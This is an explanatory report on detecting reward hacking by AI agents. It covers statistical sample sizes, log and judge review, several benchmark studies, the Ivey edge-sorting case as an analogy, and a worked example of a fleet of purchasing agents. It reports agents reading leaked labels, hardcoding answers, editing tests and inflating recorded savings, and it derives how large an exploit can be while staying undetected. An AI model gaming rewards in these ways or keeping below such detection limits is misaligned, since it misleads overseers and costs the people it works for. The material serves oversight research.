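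In half the runs, the agents were also told not to rely on leaks, duplicates or similar shortcuts, but this lowered the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. An evaluator who relied on such an instruction to rule out a shortcut would see most of the advantage remain and could mistake it for skill.

This experiment also shows the value of pairing. Prasad and colleagues matched runs by agent, task, amount of data and random seed. Of the 552 pairs with clear verdicts, the agent hacked only without the extra instruction in 55 and only with it in 27. The hacking rate was therefore 5.1 percentage points lower with the instruction, with a standard error of about 1.6 if the pairs are independent. Without pairing, the standard error would have been about 3.0, and matching the paired precision would have required more than three times as many runs.

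### Can logs separate hacking from improvement?

Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested whether an evaluator can judge a new agent before letting it act, using only records of an older one. The agents were copies of a small language model, and each had six turns to guess a secret word from a list of 156. A flawed score gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong place, while the real score rewarded solving the word quickly.

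Roussel first tried to produce a reward hacker by training models with flawed scores. All seven runs failed, although one model temporarily learned to prolong its games. Roussel then trained models to imitate a scripted cheat. One of these seemed to be a reward hacker because its real score had fallen by 0.051. But the same stream of random numbers had determined both the secret words and the agents' moves, so different agents faced different words. After Roussel gave every agent the same words, the real scores of two new models from the same recipe changed by −0.002 and +0.002. Roussel withdrew the original result as a case of the winner's curse.

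The logs contained 2,000 games by a well-behaved agent. To estimate how a new agent would score, Roussel used *importance sampling*, which weights each logged game by its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. If the two agents play very differently, a few games receive nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size*, here a fraction of the 2,000 games, measures how much usable evidence remains.

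| New agent | Effective sample size | Share of words the old agent would almost never choose |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed, harmless | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on a flawed score, but not a hacker | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much improved | 0.03 | 1% |
| Three reward hackers | 0.00 | 15–16% |

The effective sample size reflects how far an agent's play has moved from the old agent's, whether or not the change is an improvement. A collapse in it at first looked like a sign of hacking, but the much improved agent also fell below Roussel's threshold of 0.05, while the agent that had become worse stayed above it.

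Roussel then compared one hacker with a harmless agent whose weights had a similar variance. None of the six statistics met the standard, set in advance, for detecting hacking rather than just distance. The share of unusual words separates the agents in the table better, but Roussel treats it only as a possible pattern. All the hackers had learned to exploit the same flawed score, and a hacker that used familiar words might escape notice. The withdrawn candidate chose unusual words 12% of the time, but the repeat runs showed no loss in its real score. An agent with real skill and an original style might therefore look as suspicious as a hacker.

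Exploits are easier to detect when the evaluator can also measure the true objective. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) studied automatic detectors for reward hacking. Its first version, titled *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, covered 15 environments and five training algorithms. Two of its six detectors compare the reward with a measure of the true objective. Others look for unusual sequences of actions, sudden jumps in reward or extreme scores, which an agent with a new skill might also produce.

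Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes to test the detectors. The software caught 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would be much lower where hacks are rarer. If a fifth of the labelled episodes were hacks, for example, the software wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the rest. If only 1% of episodes were hacks and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in eight would be correct.

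### Reading individual trials

Reading what the agent did can be far quicker than measuring its average reward. Suppose an agent uses an exploit in 1% of its trials, each use gains one unit, and the noise is also one unit. The exploit raises the average reward by 0.01 units, so detecting it from the average takes about 61,800 trials. A reviewer who always recognises the exploit needs to read only about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three.

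Reviewers miss some exploits. If an exploit occurs in a share r of trials and a reviewer recognises it with probability s, the number of trials needed is about 3/(rs). For r = 1%, that is 600 trials if the reviewer recognises half the cases and 3,000 if a tenth.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee accuracy. The two main judges in BaitBench agreed on 93.6% of runs. Prasad and colleagues asked people to label 31 runs, mostly difficult ones. After they excluded unclear verdicts, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, or 76%. When the judges agreed with each other, they still differed from the human label in 5 of 23 cases. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary runs, but if reviewers caught only 76% of exploits, the 300 trials would become about 390.

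False alarms are a bigger problem when exploits are rare. Suppose the reviewer also flags 2% of honest trials by mistake. Among 300 trials, there would be about six false flags and two correct ones, so a single flag would be weak evidence. Detecting the exploit from the number of flags alone would take about 2,500 trials. Having someone examine the eight or so flagged trials more carefully would take much less work.

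Depending on the exploit, reviewers may need to read the record of a run as well as the submitted code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by hardcoding answers or editing the test files. These exploits often leave evidence in the code. A language-model judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. In BaitBench's coin-flip task, by contrast, both judges identified 41 runs as hacks, and in all 41 the evidence came from the record of the run and not directly from the submitted code, so someone who read only the finished program could have missed them.

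The agent's own notes can also help reveal an exploit. The agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned its method's validity in 59% of the 681 BaitBench runs that both judges classified as hacking. In the other 41%, a reviewer would have had to find the problem without such a clear admission.

Reviewers need a random sample of trials to estimate how common an exploit is, but they can find one quickly by starting with the highest scores. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the top seven of 312 runs had all broken the rules. An exploit that adds only a little to each score won't stand out this way.

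### Who decides what was intended?

Reviewers can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it was an exploit. In Ivey's case, the dispute was over whether *edge sorting*, his trick with the card backs, was cheating. An expert for the casino industry surveyed seven large British operators. Four considered edge sorting cheating, two called it illegitimate and one saw nothing wrong with it. Another expert, who had once made money by beating casinos, informally asked hundreds of people, and most did not consider it cheating.

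Mitting found neither survey helpful and applied an objective standard. Ivey had gained knowledge that players weren't meant to have, and had used the croupier as an unwitting tool, knowing that the staff didn't understand what they were doing. Mitting distinguished this from card counting and from simply taking advantage of a casino's mistake. It made no difference that Ivey sincerely believed his play was legitimate, or that the casino could easily have stopped him.

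The Court of Appeal also ruled against Ivey, but Mondaq's *Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Ltd* says the judges differed in their reasoning. The UK Supreme Court declined to define cheating fully, but said it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper given the rules and nature of the game.

An American court reached a similar result for different reasons. Ivey and his companion had won $9.6 million by edge sorting at the Borgata casino in Atlantic City. In 2016, federal judge Hillman found in *Marina District Development Co., LLC v. Ivey et al* that they had not broken the rules of baccarat or committed fraud. He ruled that they had, however, breached their contract with the casino by violating New Jersey's ban on using marked cards, even though they had never touched the cards. Hillman distinguished edge sorting from card counting, which relies on memory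 and statistics and doesn't manipulate the cards. The court decided the question because state regulators had issued no decision on the technique in more than four years. The two sides settled in 2020 during the gamblers' appeal, according to Law360's *Marina District Development Co., LLC v. Ivey et al*.

Tests of AI agents raise the same problem. One of Roussel's hackers solved 64.5% of its words, compared with 53.0% for the model it came from, but it took more turns and its real score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Someone who cared only about solving the word would call this an improvement. In BaitBench, agents were supposed to use the public test labels only through the scoring program. On the coin-flip task they often read the labels anyway, but the judges were told not to count this as hacking if it left no trace in the submitted program and the program scored close to chance on the hidden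 test. A stricter rule would have put the hacking rate above 16.3%.

Whoever sets the task therefore has to say what it is meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent. Shihab and colleagues asked five experts to agree on the true objective for each environment over three rounds of discussion. For their simulated robots, the true objectives included energy efficiency. Running faster by wasting energy could count as an exploit under that definition, but as skill to someone who wanted only speed.

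It is best to settle these definitions before anyone sees the scores. Afterwards, a developer has a reason to attribute a high score to skill, just as a casino has a reason to attribute a large win to cheating. If an agent finds a strategy that the rules don't cover, someone with no stake in the result should decide whether to allow it. Until then, the evaluator can report the agent's score with and without the strategy.

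## How large a sample does oversight need?

After deciding what counts as an exploit, an evaluator still has to decide how many results to collect. Suppose a company uses 200 AI agents to buy supplies, and each makes 10,000 purchases a year. An agent's reward for each purchase is the saving it records, measured from the supplier's first quote, and honest agents save $40 per purchase on average. An agent can exploit this scoring by getting a supplier to quote high and then come down, which records a saving the company never made. The agents keep separate memories, so one may discover this while the others do not.

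### Choosing the edge and the false alarm rate

The smallest edge worth detecting depends on the harm it does. Suppose each dollar of false savings costs the company a dollar, because the agent passes over suppliers who really were cheaper. If each agent makes 10,000 purchases a year and the company can tolerate an annual loss of $50,000 per agent, the smallest edge that matters is $50,000/10,000 = $5 per purchase.

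The false alarm rate α depends on the number of agents and the cost of an investigation, here $25,000. The company expects about two of the 200 agents to have the edge. If it tests every agent on n purchases, its expected cost is roughly

198α × $25,000 + 2 × n × $5.

The first term is the cost of investigating honest agents, and the second is what the two flawed agents cost before the test ends. A stricter α reduces the first term but increases n. With 90% power and a first guess of $100 for the noise, the total is $282,000 at α = 5%, $102,000 at 1%, $81,000 at 0.1% and $101,000 at 0.01%. The company therefore chooses 0.1%, which produces about one false alarm every five rounds of testing.

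### Estimating the noise from a pilot

The company next runs a pilot of 1,000 purchases by agents whose work its staff have checked. The rewards have a standard deviation of $100, as the company had guessed, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05. A pilot of this size measures this standard deviation to within about 5% if the rewards are roughly normal, so the required sample size is uncertain by about 10%.

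The purchases are not independent, however, because the agents buy in batches of ten from the same supplier. Kaur's paper on AI safety tests, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends the standard correction for such groups, the *design effect*

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of a group and ρ the correlation between results within it. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many purchases. A hundred batches can measure ρ only to within about 0.05 either way, so the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.45 to 2.35. This is a larger uncertainty than the one in σ, and evaluators are more likely to overlook it.

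### Reducing the sample

Part of each saving comes from movements in wholesale prices, which the agent doesn't control. If these have a correlation of 0.8 with the recorded savings, subtracting their effect leaves 36% of the variance. The noise is then effectively $100 × √(1.9 × 0.36), or about $83 per purchase. The company should also keep the raw savings, because the adjustment would hide any advantage the agent gained by predicting prices.

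At these error rates, Wald's sequential test uses on average 62% of the fixed sample size when the agent has the edge and 24% when it is honest.

Reading the negotiations can be much faster still, depending on how the agent gains its advantage. Suppose it adds a false $100 to one purchase in 20, and a reviewer recognises the trick 80% of the time. Reviewing one randomly chosen purchase then has a 4% chance of exposing the agent, and reviewing 57 has a 90% chance.

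| Step | Purchases per agent | Time at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test of one agent (α = 5%, power 80%) | 2,470 | 3 months |
| Stricter error rates for 200 agents (α = 0.1%, power 90%) | 7,650 | 9 months |
| Correction for batches | 14,500 | 17 months |
| Luck adjustment | 5,230 | 6 months |
| Sequential test, agent with the edge | 3,220 on average | 4 months |
| Sequential test, honest agent | 1,250 on average | 6 to 7 weeks |
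| Inspection, if the exploit affects one purchase in 20 | 57 | 2 days |

The other rows still matter despite the last one. An agent that gains $5 on every purchase may never do anything that looks wrong to a reviewer, and only its average gain would reveal the problem. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 1% of honest purchases, reading 57 purchases per agent produces about 113 false flags across the fleet, and someone has to check each one before the company pays for a full investigation.

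Reading runs at random can also find failed attempts at hacking, which add nothing to the average reward but show what the agent is trying to do. When METR investigated o3, its staff first read the runs with unusually high scores. They then read every run on the three task families where those runs had contained hacks, and found many more attempts, because many had failed.

Agents may report a flaw if they have somewhere to report it. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents problems with faulty tests. Adding a tool for reporting faults and a written policy against cheating reduced the share of attempts with reward hacking from 23.6% to 5.3%. The reports identified a real fault 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for an automatic monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Agents that reported a fault almost never exploited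 it, so the reports help a company find the flaw but don't identify the agents exploiting it. That may be enough for a fleet, because one honest agent's report lets the company fix the flaw for all 200 agents.

### How much an agent gains before it is flagged

The number of trials tells the company how long detection takes, but the harm depends on how much the agent gains in that time. At α = 0.1% and 90% power, the fixed test needs about 19σ²/Δ² trials. An agent that gains Δ on each of them accumulates

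(19σ²/Δ²) × Δ = 19σ²/Δ.

An agent with a smaller edge gains more in total before the company flags it. An edge one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many trials to detect, so the total gain is ten times as large.

| Edge per purchase | Purchases before detection | Total gain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 52 | $2,600 | 2 days |
| $5 | 5,230 | $26,100 | 6 months |
| $0.50 | 523,000 | $261,000 | 52 years |

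Sequential testing reduces each of these totals by about 38% on average if the company designs the test for that edge, but the pattern is the same.

The last row matters only if the agent runs for that long. Over a fixed horizon of N trials, the smallest edge that the test detects with 90% power is about 4.4σ/√N. The total gain from that edge is

N × 4.4σ/√N = 4.4σ√N.

The company can therefore be reasonably sure of catching an agent only if the agent's total gain over the period would exceed 4.4σ√N. For one agent over a year, this is about $36,000. Over four years, the undetectable edge falls from $3.60 to $1.80 per purchase, but the undetectable total doubles to $72,000. The dishonest casino employees who worked out how much they could take from each slot machine exploited this kind of limit.

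Suppose the company wants to limit the undetected loss to $20,000 per agent. Reducing the stakes shrinks σ and the gain from the exploit in the same proportion, so the company could meet this limit by making purchases about 45% smaller. It could also keep the stakes the same and end each deployment after about 3,060 purchases, or less than four months. Halving the stakes lowers the maximum undetected loss as much as cutting the number of trials by three-quarters, so restricting stakes is usually more effective.

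A shorter deployment helps only if something ends the exploit, such as fixing the scoring or erasing the agent's memory. If the company just starts a new test every quarter and discards the old results, an agent can gain up to 4.4σ√(N/4) undetected each quarter. Over a year, that adds up to twice the limit for a single continuous record. Keeping the record is safer against a small, steady edge. Running a CUSUM alongside it covers an exploit that starts late.

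The limit for a fleet depends on whether the agents share the exploit. If all 200 use it, testing them one by one could miss 200 × $36,000, or about $7.2 million a year. Testing their combined savings lowers the limit to 4.4σ√(200N), or about $510,000, because independent luck largely cancels across the agents. The combined test can detect an average edge as small as 26 cents per purchase. This requires that no shocks, such as price movements, affect all the agents at once, and that the company knows the honest average to within a few cents.

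### When the baseline is wrong

The company probably doesn't know the baseline that precisely. Its pilot of 1,000 purchases was large enough to estimate the noise, but it measured the average saving only to within about $5 at 95% confidence. That margin is as large as the edge. The honest average may also have changed since the pilot, for example because suppliers now offer larger discounts.

The table shows how often the fixed test would flag an agent if the company assumed a baseline of $40 but the honest average were different. The longer test uses four times as many purchases.

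| True honest average | Honest agents flagged, 5,230 purchases | Honest agents flagged, 20,900 purchases | Agents with a $5 edge flagged, 5,230 purchases | Agents with a $5 edge flagged, 20,900 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | Almost none | Almost none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $39 | Almost none | Almost none | 66% | Almost all |
| $40 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | Almost all |
| $41 | 1.3% | 9% | 98% | Almost all |
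| $45 | 90% | Almost all | Almost all | Almost all |

If honest agents really save $45, the company will flag about 178 of the 198 honest agents and spend about $4.5 million investigating them. If honest agents save only $35, an agent with the edge averages exactly $40 and looks ordinary. More purchases cannot correct either error, and in the first case they make the company more confident in its false accusations.

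Even a $1 error raises the expected number of false alarms in a round from 0.2 to 2.6. If the company knows that the baseline is wrong by at most b in either direction, it can guard against this by comparing each agent with the highest plausible baseline, $40 + b. If the true honest average is at the bottom of the range, an agent with the edge exceeds that baseline by only Δ − 2b. For b = $1, the margin shrinks from $5 to $3, and the test needs 2.8 times as many purchases, or about 14,500. For b = $2.50 or more, the margin disappears, so no sample is large enough.

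Measuring the baseline to within $1 at 95% confidence takes about 26,000 purchases by trusted agents. The company can use one measurement for the whole fleet, but it has to repeat the measurement when conditions change. Using the fleet's own average as the baseline adjusts automatically for changes in the market, but it cannot reveal an exploit that all the agents share. When the baseline is too uncertain, the company would do better to close the suspected flaw and see whether the savings fall, or to read the negotiations.

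### How many trials evaluators run now

A $5 edge with $83 of noise is as hard to detect as a 3-percentage-point edge in pass rate on tasks that an agent passes about half the time. Most published tests of reward hacking are too small to detect an edge of that size from scores. They can use fewer trials because they count hacks directly, through logs or judges.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, each of which offered a shortcut. The published intervals imply about 275 scored results per model. Gomez ran each of eight models 45 times per condition, with five attempts at each of nine problems. The table compares these studies with three others. It assumes independent results, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, so the true limits are probably somewhat worse.

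| Test | Results per model | Smallest detectable difference in hacking rate between two models | Smallest detectable edge over a known 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, planted bugs | 25 | About 33 points | 25 points |
| Gomez, one condition | 45 | About 18 points | 19 points |
| Prasad and colleagues | About 180 | About 13 points | 9 points |
| Thaman | About 275 | About 3.5 points, starting from 1% | 7.5 points |
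| Anthropic's behavioural audit | About 4,100 | About 0.6 points, starting from 1% | 1.9 points |

The last row is based on an audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the audit, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, and a third scores the result. The figures show what the audit could detect with 4,100 sessions if each gave a yes-or-no answer, although it scores several dozen kinds of behaviour.

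Evaluators differ in how they report uncertainty. Thaman, and Prasad and colleagues, give 95% intervals for their main rates, and Gomez gives them for the pooled comparisons. Roth and colleagues give no intervals for the hacking rates on their leaderboard. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8% rate for exploiting bugs comes from two of 25 sequences of games, which gives a 95% interval of 1% to 26%.

Intervals matter most when the count is zero. Gomez's combined intervention eliminated hacking in six of the eight models, but a model with no hacks in 45 attempts could have a true rate of up to 6%. The evidence for a reduction across all eight models is much stronger, though Gomez cautions that nine problems are too few to show how well it would carry over to other problems. Thaman found no hacks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the standard tasks, with an upper limit of 1.3%. On harder versions of the same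 tasks, the rate was 1.8%. That increase is not statistically significant for this model alone, but hacking rose in all 13 models. A limit measured on easy tasks may therefore be too low for the work an agent does in actual use.

Some samples are small because agents are expensive to run. Thaman paid $5 to $50 per episode. Kaur calculates that showing a fall in a harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 trials for each of two models. At Thaman's prices, those trials would cost $37,000 to $368,000 in total. The stricter error rates in the company's plan would require about 11,400 trials per model. Kaur found that eight widely used safety tests, with up to 2,100 prompts each, had only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting such a fall.

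Many reports also omit the numbers needed for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, four of 328 prompts were counted as harmful cases, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users experience.

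*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest for forecasting agents and calculates how many predictions an agent needs to show that it is better than the market price. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 predictions at 80% power, and detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

Developers can collect far larger samples from training than from separate tests. Anthropic screened training episodes on a large set of coding tasks for cheating that had earned a reward. It found such cheating in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Distinguishing 0.06% from 0.12% takes about 31,000 episodes per model. Anthropic reports 95% intervals but warns that each model trained on a different mix of tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Screening more episodes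 would not remove this baseline error.

The same report includes a comparison that was too small to establish a difference between two models. In a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent using a computer, attacks succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic says this difference cannot be distinguished from noise. If those were the true rates, confirming the difference would take about 13,400 attempts per model, and probably more because the 2,800 attempts covered only 14 scenarios.

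Direct counting may be impractical for still rarer behaviour. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator would need about 92,000 trials without a harmful result to accept that the harm rate is 0.005% rather than 0.01%. Anthropic acknowledges that no feasible number of audit sessions could characterise some rare behaviours well.

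Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, propose making the behaviour more common before counting it. They compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety training, then push the model in the opposite direction until it fails often. From one sample of failures, they estimate the failure rate at that setting and how quickly it changes with the size of the push, then extrapolate to the original model. They could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled responses, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

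That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-1,000 problem from a one-in-100,000 problem, but not to confirm that a change to the model halved the rate. The method also requires access to both versions of the model. Because it needs a precise definition of the failure, it can measure a known exploit but can't discover a new one.
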